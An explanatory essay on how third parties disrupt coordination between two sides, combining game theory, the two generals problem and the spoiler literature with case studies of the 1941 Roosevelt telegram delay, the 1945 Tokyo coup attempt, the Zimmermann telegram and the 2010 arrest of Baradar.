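# Third parties that disrupt communication to stop two sides from coordinating

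## How a third party can keep two sides from confirming an agreement

Two armed forces have agreed to stop hostile action at dawn. During the night, each commander wants to confirm that the other still intends to go through with it, because a force that lowers its guard alone may not survive. The confirmation has to travel over some channel, such as a radio link, a cable, an envoy or a mediator. A third party that would lose from the peace can disrupt that channel, without having to defeat either army or persuade either commander to abandon the deal.

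A disrupter is a third party that acts to keep two sides from coordinating. It may be an outside state, an armed group, a hardline faction within one side or a program on a computer network, and the two sides may be governments, armies or pieces of software. Political scientists know disrupters mainly as parties that wreck peace agreements. Computer scientists encountered much the same problem while working out what machines can agree on when messages between them are lost.

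### The stand-down game

A small game with made-up payoffs shows how little a disrupter has to do. Each side chooses whether to stand down or stay armed, and receives:

| | The other side stands down | The other side stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| Stand down | 10 | -30 |
| Stay armed | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one side believes the other will stand down with probability p. Its expected payoff from standing down is then 10p - 30(1 - p), or 40p - 30, while its payoff from staying armed is 0 whatever the other side does. Standing down is therefore worth the risk when p is at least 0.75, which is the threshold belief. More generally, if a side gains g when both stand down and loses l when it stands down alone, the threshold is l/(g + l), which rises as l increases.

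Neither commander wants to cheat, because staying armed while the other stands down earns 0 instead of 10. A commander who is confident that the other will stand down will therefore do the same. But a commander who expects the other to stay armed does best to stay armed too, so if both expect this, both will stay armed.

Suppose both commanders start the night with p at 0.9, so standing down has an expected payoff of 6. Then a message fails to arrive or a rumour spreads, and one commander's estimate falls to 0.7. Standing down now has an expected payoff of -2, so that commander stays armed. The stand-down fails even though the payoffs of 10, -30 and 0 haven't changed and both sides want it as much as before.

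The disrupter can also succeed by targeting only one side. If commander A thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that commander B has lost confidence, A's estimate of the chance that B will disarm also falls below 0.75. A then stays armed despite having no doubt about B's good faith.

The stand-down game isolates the failures that come from doubt alone, because in it neither side wants to catch the other with its guard down. In many real wars each side would like to do that, and then even perfect communication might not save the deal.

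### Why one confirmation calls for another

Two sides that doubt whether their messages are arriving can ask for confirmations, but a puzzle from the 1970s, the two generals problem, shows why confirmations can't remove all doubt. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack together they win, and if one attacks alone it loses, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured by the enemy. Even if every message gets through, the generals can never coordinate an attack, because whoever sent the last message can't be sure it arrived.

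Two generals whose messages may be intercepted can never fully confirm an agreement to attack together. Suppose General A sends word to attack at dawn, and General B receives it. A does not know that B received it, and B, realising this, expects A to hold back. So B sends a confirmation, and it arrives. A now knows that B received the plan, but B does not know whether the confirmation arrived. A therefore has to confirm the confirmation, and then A does not know whether that message arrived. Whoever sent the last message is always in doubt, and an induction on the number of messages proves that no finite number removes the doubt.

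The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two sides when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level of this knowledge, which *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) describes in terms of depth, so no finite number of messages can make the fact common knowledge.

The upper levels of "I know that you know" affect what people can do, as Halpern and Moses show with an old puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other's mud but not their own, so each already knows that at least one child is muddy. Their father says this aloud to both, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no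 mud and known from the announcement that he was the muddy one. He did not know, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out, because Alice would not have known that Bob had heard. One public announcement can achieve what a long run of private messages cannot, so a disrupter has good reason to keep two sides from speaking in public or meeting face to face.

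The generals require certainty, but commanders in the stand-down game need only 0.75 confidence, so ordinary message loss need not stop them. Suppose each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, and B will stand down if A's dawn message arrives. A can send that one message, be 0.9 confident that B received it, and stand down without waiting for a reply.

Suppose the two sides now add a confirmation, and A stands down only if it arrives. The confirmation would make A certain that B has the dawn message. If it doesn't arrive, either the dawn message was lost (probability 0.1) or B received it and the confirmation was lost (0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09). The probability that B has the message is then 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, so A stays armed. A is less confident than if they had never arranged a confirmation, when the probability would have been 0.9.

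### What a disrupter can do

The dawn stand-down gives the disrupter several openings:

- Blocking: the disrupter transmits noise over the commanders' radio frequency, which is jamming, or cuts the cable, and the dawn message never arrives.
- Delaying: a sympathiser in the telegraph office holds the message until mid-morning, when one side has already stood down and the other has not.
- Reading: an eavesdropper lets the message through but learns the hour and the terms, and leaks them to politicians who will denounce them. Reading messages meant for someone else is interception.
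- Forging: someone changes "dawn" to "noon" in transit, or sends a false cancellation in a commander's name. Both are tampering.
- Removing the messenger: police arrest the envoy on the road, and two willing sides have nobody to carry the next word.
- Provoking: gunmen shell a village an hour before dawn, and one commander wonders whether the other ordered it. A provocation touches no message at all. It works as a signal about what the other side intends, or about what it can control.

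These methods also weaken trust in messages the third party never touched. If a commander comes to believe that three in ten messages bearing the other side's seal are false, a genuine message can raise p to at most about 0.7, so the commander stays armed even after receiving the confirmation.

Deliberate loss, where someone stops messages from arriving, differs from ordinary loss through faults, congestion or damage, even when the same number of messages go missing. A bad line that loses one message in ten will mostly lose routine traffic, but a disrupter who can stop only one in ten will pick the most important one, which in the arrangement above is the confirmation. B receives the dawn message, assumes only ordinary loss, puts the chance that A will receive the confirmation at 0.9, and stands down. A receives nothing and stays armed, so B gets -30.

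The disrupter can also react to what the commanders do. Repetition works very well against ordinary loss. If each copy of a message has an independent one-in-ten chance of going missing, three copies will all be lost one time in a thousand. But a disrupter on the line can stop all three, and if the commanders switch to a second channel, it can try to follow them there. The disrupter may not even have to act. If B believes there is a three-in-ten chance that a disrupter will stop the confirmation, and ordinary loss remains at one in ten, B puts the chance that A will hear back at 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, and so stays armed even on a night when nobody interferes with the line.

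In practice the commanders would not have such precise numbers. Halpern points out that even the chance of losing a message to congestion is very hard to characterise, and that nobody can say with much confidence whether a malicious party wants merely to delay a decision or to make the parties reach different ones. The disrupter's aim matters to the commanders too, because one who wants the war to continue is content when both sides stay armed, while one who wants to ruin B will try to get B to disarm alone. Computer scientists have generally designed for the worst case instead of estimating the odds. That standard is hard to meet, and the stand-down game suggests that people can sometimes manage without meeting it.

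### Spoilers, and who counts as a third party

Scholars of civil war usually call those who disrupt peace spoilers. Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, applied the term to leaders and parties who believe that a peace emerging from negotiations threatens their "power, worldview, and interests" and who use violence to undermine it. Stedman (2000), in a chapter of the same title, writes that spoilers exist only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed an agreement.

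Stedman distinguishes spoilers inside a peace process from spoilers outside it. An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then fails to carry out its main obligations. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia signed the Paris accords but refused to demobilise, and the rebel movement UNITA in Angola signed in 1991 but went back to war when it lost the 1992 election. Inside spoilers tend to act stealthily because they want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them. An outside spoiler never joined the process, or left it, and tends to use open violence. Stedman says its favourite tactics are killing moderates who support a negotiated peace, timing massacres to coincide with progress in the talks, and allying with conservatives in the army and police.

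Protecting a channel from an inside spoiler is difficult because the spoiler's false confirmations arrive on time and from the right sender.

Stedman puts the death toll at about 300,000 after UNITA returned to war, and at more than 800,000 in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which Hutu extremists launched after rejecting a peace accord. These are the worst cases of spoiling, though, and the usual case may be different. Andrew Reiter examined 300 civil war agreements signed since the start of the 1990s. Nascimento (2018), in *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers*, reports his conclusion that spoiling seriously threatens an agreement only in particular circumstances and can even strengthen peace in the longer run. According to Reiter, actors often spoil in order to bargain, and by no means all spoilers are extremists opposed to peace.

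Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Challenges to peacebuilding*, object that the word "spoiler" tends to reflect the mediator's point of view. Outside sponsors usually bring a template (elections, free markets, the rule of law), and whoever resists it is called a spoiler, even where the terms on offer are unfair. They argue that any party may spoil at some stage, so they treat spoiling as a tactic rather than a type of actor. Their definition does not require violence, and it includes outside states, diaspora groups and companies that support spoilers from a distance. Some contributors to their volume disagreed and thought spoilers were easy enough to identify by their opposition to the process. A paper from the London School of Economics agrees with the critics and recommends using "spoiling" as a verb to describe behaviour, partly because labels affect who gets access to whom.

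The term is nevertheless still used. American University's *Trump's approach to Netanyahu's tactics may have been key to Gaza ceasefire* (2025) quotes Stedman's definition and suggests that countering spoiling was largely why President Trump succeeded where President Biden had not. The tactics in that title are those of Israel's prime minister, who leads one of the two sides, so a party to the conflict can also be a disrupter.

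The third party can also be a faction within one of the two sides. Pearlman, in *Spoiling Inside and Out*, argues that when a group has no settled rules about who represents it, its factions will often compete with each other through how they act towards the enemy. Peace talks raise the standing of whoever is invited, normally the leaders of the dominant faction. Weaker factions therefore stand to lose influence whatever the terms, and violence may be their best way to prevent that. Pearlman's evidence comes from two episodes in the Palestinian national movement. After the 1973 war, the leadership of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) tried to gain a seat at the Geneva peace conference, while smaller factions, which had kept their own strategies and structures inside the PLO, carried out attacks to prevent it. Pearlman finds that the struggle over who should speak for the Palestinians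 mattered at least as much in those attacks as the factions' attitude to Israel, which was most commentators' explanation.

Such a faction counts as a third party because it has its own stakes and can act without its leaders' consent. Standing down might be worth 10 to the leadership but zero or less to the faction. The enemy sees only an attack from the other side's territory and has to guess whether the leadership ordered it, tolerated it or could not stop it. The German research institute SWP describes potential spoilers at the negotiating table, behind it and underneath it, and finds them on all sides.

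The term "disrupter" refers to an actor's effect on the coordination of two others, whether or not their agreement deserved to succeed. In the two generals problem, the generals are planning an attack, and the enemy who captures their messenger is defending itself. Investigators who break up a price-fixing ring by reading its messages are also disrupters, as is a small country that exposes its neighbours' plan to divide it.

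## Japanese officers delay a peace appeal in 1941 and try to stop the surrender broadcast in 1945

Factions in the Japanese army interfered with crucial messages at the start and end of the Pacific War. In December 1941, staff officers used a few telephone calls to delay a personal appeal for peace from President Franklin Roosevelt to Emperor Hirohito. In August 1945, a group of officers tried to keep Hirohito's surrender speech off the air. They murdered two people and used a regiment of guards to occupy the imperial palace overnight, but the speech was broadcast on schedule.

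### The path of Roosevelt's message

By December 1941, Japan and the United States had been negotiating for months over Japan's war in China and its troops in French Indochina, while the United States refused to sell Japan oil. In *President Roosevelt to Emperor Hirohito of Japan* (1941), Roosevelt asked Japan to withdraw the troops from Indochina. He assured Hirohito that the United States had no intention of moving in if they left, and offered to seek the same assurance from the East Indies, Malaya, Thailand and even China.

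Messages to the Emperor usually went through the Japanese embassy in Washington, but Roosevelt sent his 1941 peace appeal directly. JACAR's *Ambassadors Nomura and Kurusu report to Japan that US President Roosevelt had*, a commentary from Japan's official archive of historical records, describes this as exceptional. Roosevelt told Secretary of State Cordell Hull to send the appeal in a simple code to Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo. He wrote that this "saves time" and that he didn't mind if someone intercepted it.

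Most of the times below come from sworn evidence that Grew gave for the Tokyo war crimes tribunal in 1946, and prosecutors supplied the others. Tokyo was fourteen hours ahead of Washington.

| Tokyo time | Washington time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Dec, 9:40 a.m. | 6 Dec, 7:40 p.m. | American officials tell the press that a message is going to the Emperor |
| 10:00 a.m. | 8:00 p.m. | Hull cables Grew that the message is on its way |
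| 11:00 a.m. | 9:00 p.m. | Hull sends the message, marked "triple priority" |
| Noon | 10:00 p.m. | The Tokyo telegraph office stamps it as received |
| 3:00 p.m. | 7 Dec, 1:00 a.m. | An American radio station reports that Roosevelt has written to the Emperor |
| 9:00 p.m. | 7:00 a.m. | Hull's first cable reaches Grew |
| 10:30 p.m. | 8:30 a.m. | The message reaches Grew |
| 8 Dec, 12:15 a.m. | 10:15 a.m. | Grew reads it to Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo |
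| 2:05 a.m. | 12:05 p.m. | Japanese troops land at Kota Bharu in Malaya |
| About 3:00 a.m. | 1:00 p.m. | Togo takes the message to the Emperor |
| 3:20 a.m. | 1:20 p.m. | The attack on Pearl Harbor begins |

The message crossed the Pacific in about an hour and then took ten and a half hours to cross Tokyo.

Tateki Shirao, who had run the censorship department at the Ministry of Communications, explained the delay to the tribunal on 14 November 1946. On 29 November 1941 a friend, Lieutenant Colonel Morio Tomura of the Army General Staff, rang him at home and said that all foreign telegrams were to be delayed by five hours for security reasons. Shirao telephoned the central telegraph office at once. The order covered incoming and outgoing telegrams, except those of the Japanese government and, Shirao thought, the German and Italian governments. On 6 December Tomura changed the delay to five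 hours and ten hours on alternate days. The next day he rang again to make it fifteen hours from then on. Shirao thought it was also Tomura who told him that afternoon what Roosevelt's message contained. Shirao knew the contents by 6 p.m. at the latest, more than four hours before Grew, who was to deliver the message, saw it.

Under cross-examination, Shirao admitted that the General Staff had no authority to give his department orders. His department had treated Tomura's call as a request from the army. He also could not remember Tomura ever confirming the instructions in writing.

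It is unclear whether anyone singled out Roosevelt's message. Prosecutors told the tribunal that the postal authorities had held it on "deliberate orders", according to a November 1946 newspaper report, *Far East War Crimes* (Papers Past). But its delay is close to the ten-hour setting of a rule that Tomura had made the day before it arrived, so Shirao's testimony fits a blanket delay just as well as a targeted one. A blanket delay is also deliberate, and it helps the disrupter because nobody has to spot the dangerous message in time. Other embassies' telegrams run late too, so an ambassador has less reason to suspect that someone is holding his.

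Takeo Iguchi, a former Japanese diplomat, believes the General Staff did target the letter. According to Ishii's (2013) review of Iguchi's book *Kaisen shinwa*, Iguchi argues that staff officers seized and decoded the letter because they did not want the Emperor to see it before the war began. Iguchi cites postwar testimony that Tomura drew his sword in the office of the head of the central telegraph office and threatened to cut him down if he disobeyed. Ishii considers the book a persuasive circumstantial case that doesn't settle the dispute. Iguchi acknowledged "great opposition" in Japan, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Japan's Military Stopped Warning of Pearl Harbor Attack, Says Iguchi*.

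Japan's final note to Washington was also late that day. The last of its fourteen parts, which ended the negotiations, was due to leave Tokyo at about 1 a.m. on 7 December, but the Foreign Ministry did not send it until 4:38 p.m. At 2:20 and 3:32 that afternoon, the ministry had sent two telegrams correcting 175 garbled or missing passages in the earlier parts, as The Japan Times' *Historian seeks to clear embassy of Pearl Harbor sneak attack infamy* (2014) reports. The embassy had orders to deliver the note at 1 p.m. Washington time, twenty minutes before the attack, but delivered it at 2:20. Iguchi, whose father was the embassy's counsellor, argues that the army caused the delay to preserve the element of surprise.

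For decades, the accepted explanation in Japan for the delay was an undisciplined embassy and a diplomat who typed with one finger. Defence lawyers at the tribunal had a reason to promote this explanation, because a 1947 draft of their guidelines included an instruction to blame slow work at the embassy. If Iguchi is right, the delay was deliberate and went unrecognised as such for some sixty years.

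### What prompt delivery could have changed

Declassified diplomatic records, which The Japan Times reported on, suggest that the tribunal's prosecutors believed prompt delivery of the telegram might have prevented the war, because the Emperor could have called off the attack.

Once Grew had the message, it took four and a half hours to reach Emperor Hirohito. If the same steps had begun at noon, he would have had it by about 4:30 p.m., nearly eleven hours before the attack on Pearl Harbor, which was enough time to radio the fleet. He could also have consulted sceptics. On 29 November, the day of Tomura's first call, he had asked a group of elder statesmen for their views. Admiral Okada had grave doubts about Japan's supplies, and Prince Konoye, a former prime minister, saw no need to rush into war merely because the talks had failed.

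Iguchi thinks war could have been avoided even at the last moment, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Teaching Pearl Harbor*. But the Japanese carriers were already steaming towards Hawaii the day before Hull delivered his last major proposal on 26 November. In a review of *Demystifying Pearl Harbor*, the English edition of Iguchi's book, Cortazzi calls the momentum for war immense "if not unstoppable".

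Roosevelt's letter was also a weak attempt to prevent war, since it asked for a withdrawal and made no offer on oil. The reply suggests that the letter had little chance of changing minds in Tokyo. Grew (1941) reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Togo handed him a copy of Japan's final note that morning and said the Emperor wished it to serve as his answer to Roosevelt. The Foreign Ministry had sent thirteen of the note's fourteen parts to the telegraph office by 12:20 a.m. on 7 December, more than ten hours before Hull sent Roosevelt's letter.

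The delay therefore probably eliminated a small chance of a postponement and an even smaller chance of peace. Unlike the commanders in the stand-down game, Japan's leaders had already decided on a surprise attack. A prompt assurance can help a hesitating government, but it is much less useful to one that has already sent its fleet.

### The attempt to stop the surrender broadcast

By August 1945 the Japanese government wanted to end the war, but many army officers wanted to keep fighting. On 10 August the government told the Allies, through the governments of Sweden and Switzerland, that it intended to accept the surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration. Shimizu describes this route in a study of wartime intelligence in neutral countries.

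Lieutenant Colonel Masao Inaba of the War Ministry had drafted a statement calling on soldiers to fight to the end. When two colleagues learned that the cabinet was about to hint at surrender, they rushed the statement out without the approval of the army minister, Korechika Anami. The head of the government's information bureau let it through because he feared that younger officers might kill Anami if he blocked it. On 11 August newspapers published the statement in Anami's name. It told the army to fight on even if that meant "chewing grass" and "eating dirt".

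The statement was a provocation, whether or not it was meant as one, because it gave the Allies a reason to doubt the offer they had just received. The government feared that the Allies would respond with a third atomic bomb, so officials broadcast Japan's position abroad as news, in English and in Morse code, to get it past the military censors in time. The Allies therefore did not have to rely only on notes sent through neutral capitals, and the officers who controlled the censorship could not hold the news for ten hours.

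When Allied aircraft dropped leaflets over Japan describing the exchange of notes, Koichi Kido, Emperor Hirohito's closest adviser, feared that the news would set off a military coup and urged the Emperor to move faster. Hirohito doubted that a printed decree would persuade the armed forces to surrender, so he decided to speak to the country himself. Late on 14 August, technicians from NHK, the national broadcaster, recorded him twice at the palace and kept the first recording as a backup.

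Major Kenji Hatanaka and his fellow conspirators had already begun to act at about 9:30 that evening. They won over Colonel Toyojiro Haga, whose regiment of Imperial Guards was inside the palace grounds, by falsely telling him that Anami and other senior commanders had joined them. After 1 a.m. they went to Lieutenant General Takeshi Mori, the commander of the Guards division. When Mori refused to help, Hatanaka killed him, and another officer killed Mori's brother-in-law. Hatanaka then put Mori's official stamp on a forged order sending more troops to occupy the palace and "protect" the Emperor.

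The rebels disarmed the palace police, blocked the entrances and cut nearly all the telephone wires. They detained eighteen people, including NHK staff, and spent hours looking for the recordings. The palace was under a blackout, and they did not recognize many of the room names. A chamberlain, Yoshihiro Tokugawa, knew where the recordings were but told the rebels he did not, even when they threatened to disembowel him. Court staff had put the recordings in a safe in a small office used by one of the Empress's attendants, and later hid them in a pile of documents.

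Shortly before 5 a.m. Hatanaka took a pistol to the NHK studios, which rebels had seized, to broadcast his own appeal. The announcer, Morio Tateno, refused to give up the morning broadcast, even at gunpoint. Hatanaka gave up a little over an hour later, after a telephone call from the Eastern District Army, which was responsible for the Tokyo region. The army's commander, Shizuichi Tanaka, had gone to the palace at dawn and persuaded the troops to return to their barracks. The coup was over by 8 a.m. Palace staff smuggled the two recordings out, one in a lacquer box and the other in a lunch bag.

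The coup failed only partly because the rebels could not find the recordings. Hatanaka had expected the rest of the army to rise once it saw the palace occupied, so the rebels had a coordination problem of their own. An officer who joined alone faced ruin, so each needed to believe that others would join, and Hatanaka used lies and a forged order to convince them. Anami and the army's other most senior officers had already met in one room and signed a written pledge to carry out the Emperor's decision, which gave each of them reason to believe that the others would not join a coup. The chief of staff was worried about the air units, so a colleague went next door and got the air commander's signature too. When Haga discovered that the army was not behind the coup, he ordered Hatanaka out of the palace.

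Much like the father's announcement in the muddy children puzzle, the broadcast reached people who knew that others were listening too. NHK had told the country the evening before, and again at 7:21 a.m., that the Emperor would speak at noon. He spoke in formal classical Japanese and never used the word "surrender", which confused many listeners, and an announcer had to explain afterwards that the war was lost.

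### Why the delay held and the seizure failed

Delaying a message prevents coordination only if it leaves too little time to act before a deadline. Roosevelt's message reached the Tokyo telegraph office fifteen hours and twenty minutes before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japanese officers held it for ten and a half hours. Decoding it, arranging a late-night meeting and taking it to the Emperor took another four and a half hours, which left about twenty minutes before the attack. The same delay would have made almost no difference if the message had been an invitation to talks a week later.

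Delay is also hard to prove while it is happening, because a late message may be stuck in a queue or waiting for a clerk. The noon stamp on Roosevelt's telegram showed how long the Tokyo office had kept it, but Grew could not read the stamp until he had the telegram. The radio report at 3 p.m. was better evidence because it came by another route. Anyone listening in Tokyo could learn from it that a letter was on its way, but not what the letter said or which channel it was coming through. If Washington had broadcast the full text, holding up the telegram would have achieved very little, although the Emperor might have found a public appeal harder to accept. In August 1945 Japanese officials did send the substance of their position by a second route.

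Seizing a message can stop it permanently only if the disrupter gets every copy and blocks every other route. The rebels of 1945 were searching for two recordings. Even if they had destroyed both, the Allies would still have known Japan's position, newspapers would still have had the text of the speech, and Hirohito could have recorded it again. To keep him silent, the rebels would have had to take him captive and hold the palace against the army, which by morning had ordered them to leave.

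The occupation was also easy to notice, unlike Tomura's telephone calls. Tanaka realized within hours from the dead officers, blocked gates and cut wires that something was wrong, while there was still time to act before noon. A second route helps only if the same people can't close it too, which applies to AI agents with several connections as much as to the Japanese cabinet. In 1941 the Japanese embassy's telegrams were exempt from Shirao's order, so Roosevelt's letter might have travelled faster by the usual diplomatic route. But if Iguchi is right about the final note, the army could apparently delay the Foreign Ministry's telegrams as well.

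## Messages read and negotiators seized in 1917 and 2010

Japanese officers tried to stop messages from arriving in time in 1941 and 1945, but a disrupter can also let messages through and read them on the way. In 1917 Britain read Germany's secret offer of an alliance to Mexico and showed it to the United States, the alliance's target. In early 2010 intercepted communications led to a raid in which Pakistani officers arrested the Taliban's second-in-command, Abdul Ghani Baradar, and secret peace contacts with the Taliban broke off. Two false envoys then damaged what was left of them.

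### The route of the Zimmermann telegram

On the first day of the First World War, Britain cut Germany's transatlantic telegraph cable. Germany then had to send its telegrams to the Americas through neutral countries or over cables that crossed enemy territory, according to *The Zimmermann Telegram*, a history in the US intelligence journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*. Cutting the cable had pushed German traffic onto channels that Britain could read. The Admiralty's codebreakers, known as Room 40, took over German diplomatic traffic in 1915, according to History of Government's *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017).

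One of the remaining routes belonged to the United States, which was still neutral. *The Zimmermann Telegram* (Bellamy, 2016) describes how President Woodrow Wilson, who hoped to broker a peace, suggested in December 1916 that Germany send its proposals over the State Department's cable. The German ambassador in Washington, Johann von Bernstorff, promised that his government would use the cable only for peace terms, but Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, broke that promise within three weeks.

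On 16 January 1917 the German foreign ministry gave the American embassy in Berlin a coded dispatch, which it said concerned the Allies' reply to Wilson. The Americans forwarded it through Copenhagen and London without being able to read it, and Room 40 intercepted it at a relay station in the far west of England. Part of it was a telegram for Mexico. In it, Germany said it would begin unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February, sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. Germany proposed that if this brought the United States into the war, Mexico would fight on Germany's side in return for money and the recovery of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

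Bernstorff's staff forwarded the telegram to Heinrich von Eckardt, the German envoy in Mexico City, on 19 January. Eckardt did not have the new code, so they re-encoded the message in an older one that Room 40 had already mostly worked out.

### How Britain hid its source

Britain wanted the United States in the war, and the telegram could help. But showing it to Washington would reveal to the Germans that Britain could read their codes, and to the Americans that Britain was reading traffic on their cable. The decrypted text also had gaps, which might make people doubt it.

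Admiral William Hall, the director of naval intelligence, solved these problems by obtaining a second copy. Bernstorff had used a commercial telegraph company, so its office in Mexico City would have the message on file. On 10 February a British agent known only as "Mr. H" bribed an employee to hand it over. This copy was in the older code, so Room 40 could fill the gaps. It also carried the date and heading Bernstorff's embassy had given it, so anyone who saw it in print would look for a leak in Mexico.

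Britain still held the telegram back. The United States had broken off relations with Germany on 3 February over the submarines, and the British hoped it would go to war without further prompting. When it had not done so by late February, they gave the telegram to the American ambassador in London, along with the Mexican cover story. American officials then strengthened that story by obtaining Western Union's copy of the coded message in Washington and sending it to London, where a member of their embassy deciphered it with keys from Room 40. This allowed Wilson to say truthfully that he had the text from his own officials.

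Newspapers printed the Zimmermann telegram on 1 March 1917. Some Americans thought it was a British forgery, including Senator Benjamin Tillman, who called it an outright fraud. Zimmermann ended the argument on 3 March by admitting that he had written it.

*Cryptologic Quarterly* printed its history with a translation of the German inquiry into the leak, dated 4 April 1917. The investigators reasoned that the State Department would not have delivered the dispatch to the German embassy if the department could read it, and that the submarine announcement of 31 January had clearly surprised Washington. Both points were sound, but the British had read the dispatch. The investigators considered whether the English secret service had helped the Americans break the older code, but thought it improbable because the published text had no gaps, even in "Arizona", which took up four code groups. Hall's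 second copy had made the complete text possible.

So the investigators looked for a traitor. Twelve officials in Washington could open the filing cabinet that held the deciphered telegram, and most of them had been alone in the office. The lock on the code cabinet was worn, and nobody had changed its combination since 1902. The investigators concluded that someone had probably leaked the text, although the officials' superiors vouched for all of them. A government that suspects a leak has little reason to change its codes, and it may start to distrust its clerks.

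### What the interception changed

Britain did not stop the offer from reaching Mexico. Eckardt had the full text on 19 January, and on 5 February Zimmermann told him to open discussions at once instead of waiting for war. Eckardt then had more than three weeks before the newspapers published the story.

Mexico refused, and it probably would have refused even if Britain had kept quiet. Its relations with the United States were bad enough to make the offer plausible. American troops had occupied the port of Veracruz for seven months in 1914, and in 1916 others had crossed the border to hunt the bandit Pancho Villa. But Mexico would have had to attack a much stronger neighbour while relying on help from across the Atlantic, and Germany had needed an American cable just to send the proposal. In the stand-down game, the loss from acting without effective help was very large, so Mexico would have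 needed to be nearly certain that help would come. Publication warned the United States, which made an already weak offer even less attractive.

The effect in Washington was greater, though also hard to isolate. On the day the telegram was published, the House of Representatives voted 403 to 13 to arm merchant ships, but the bill failed in the Senate. Most of Wilson's cabinet called for war on 20 March, after German submarines had sunk three American ships. Wilson cited the telegram when he asked Congress for war on 2 April. *The Zimmermann Telegram* in *Cryptologic Quarterly* plausibly concludes that submarine warfare would very probably have drawn the United States into the war eventually, and that the telegram greatly hastened its entry.

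Britain also helped to close the channel that Wilson had opened for peace terms. Wilson was still appealing to the Senate for a "peace without victory" on 22 January, but Germany had already decided on the submarine campaign, so peace was already unlikely. The message that did the damage was genuine. A disrupter who reads a channel may find that one side has already written something it needs to hide from the other.

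### The arrest of Abdul Ghani Baradar

By early 2010 the United States and its allies had been fighting the Taliban in Afghanistan for more than eight years. Many of the Taliban's leaders lived in Pakistan, which had long backed the movement. Baradar ran the Taliban's military operations and its leadership council, the Quetta Shura, and answered only to the movement's head, Mullah Omar. He belonged to the same tribe as Afghanistan's president, Hamid Karzai. Thomas Ruttig writes in *The Taliban Arrest Wave in Pakistan* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2010) that Baradar seems to have used that tie to reach Karzai's relatives without going through Pakistan.

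Pakistani officers seized Baradar in Karachi in late January or early February, and officials at first described the capture as luck. American agencies had intercepted communications about a meeting of militants who might have a link to him. They tipped off the Pakistanis, who raided the meeting and only later realized whom they had caught. "No one knew what they were getting," a US official said, according to NDTV's *Arrest of Taliban No. 2 was largely luck*.

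In August, Pakistani officials gave Dexter Filkins of the New York Times a very different account, which NPR's *Top Taliban Commander Arrested, C.I.A. Played, 'The New York Times' Reports* summarises. They said they had set out to catch Baradar because he was holding secret peace talks with the Afghan government that excluded Pakistan. They had narrowed his location to a couple of square miles of Karachi but could not find him, so they asked the CIA for help. CIA agents brought special equipment and led them to him within hours. Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan deliberately scuttled Afghan peace talks* (2010) quotes one official saying that Baradar and the others "were trying to make a deal without us". Pakistan detained another 22 Taliban leaders and later released many of them.

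American intelligence officials told Filkins that they had known they were after a "bad guy" but not how important he was. This denial is compatible with both stories, because in each the building was found with American technology and the Americans did not know who was inside. The stories differ over whether the Pakistani officers knew.

CBS News' *Taliban Arrests Derailed Secret UN Talks* reports that the Pakistani military's spokesman, General Athar Abbas, said in March 2010 that the arrest had "nothing to do with the talks". The best evidence that there were talks to disrupt comes from Kai Eide, who had just stepped down as the UN's envoy to Afghanistan. He said in the same article that he and colleagues had been meeting senior Taliban figures since the spring of 2009, in Dubai among other places. The contacts were at an early stage but growing more frequent, and they stopped when the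 arrests began. One of Karzai's advisers said that Baradar had also agreed to take part in a peace conference that Karzai was planning. The Afghan government denied having talked to Baradar, and the Taliban and the UN had earlier denied a reported meeting in Dubai, but parties to secret talks usually deny them.

Analysts writing that spring disagreed about the raid but mostly agreed about what followed. Tellis (2010), in *Beradar, Pakistan, and the Afghan Taliban*, thought the capture was entirely accidental. He argued that Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, could not quietly release Baradar, as it had other embarrassing prisoners, because the Americans were too closely involved. But he saw later arrests as an attempt to seize control of negotiations that Pakistan expected to end the war. Joshi (2010), in *What does the Baradar arrest mean?*, also called the capture an accident that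 Pakistan quickly exploited.

Ruttig was more suspicious. He wrote that all the recently arrested Taliban leaders had been seeking talks outside the channels that Pakistan controlled. That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because negotiators have to travel, telephone and meet strangers, so an untargeted sweep would catch many of them. Some of Ruttig's details are harder to explain by chance. One of the men, Maulawi Kabir, had been living openly in a large house and driving a car with diplomatic plates. Two others had been in custody for months before anyone announced it.

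The August account is also open to doubt, because the officials who gave it were anonymous and gained by appearing to have planned everything. Small Wars Journal suggests that they wanted everyone to understand that Pakistan would control the end of the war. Most of the evidence fits an accidental capture followed by a deliberate decision to keep Baradar prisoner. Whether the capture was planned made little difference to the talks, since he was out of reach either way.

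The arrest of the Taliban's No. 2 also damaged Pakistan's standing. Rustam Shah Mohmand, a former Pakistani ambassador to Kabul, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why arrest of Taliban No. 2 could undercut peace talks* that his country had destroyed its own credentials as a mediator. Pakistan could still arrest negotiators, though, and such arrests can also push talks forward. In January 2019 Pakistani authorities detained and then freed Hafiz Mohibullah, a commander closely involved in talks with the United States. Reuters' *Taliban officials say Pakistan applying pressure over Afghan talks* (2019) reports that Taliban officials saw this as pressure to talk to the Afghan government as well.

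### Reading first and striking later

Room 40 had already used a decrypted message to pick a target in 1915. On 1 September, British soldiers boarded a ship near Falmouth and seized James Archibald, an American journalist carrying papers for the Germans. His briefcase held progress reports on sabotage by two German attachés in the United States. Britain leaked the reports to the American press, and by December Germany had to recall both men. Bellamy tells the story as a prelude to the telegram. It is the simpler case because the British read about a courier and then seized him.

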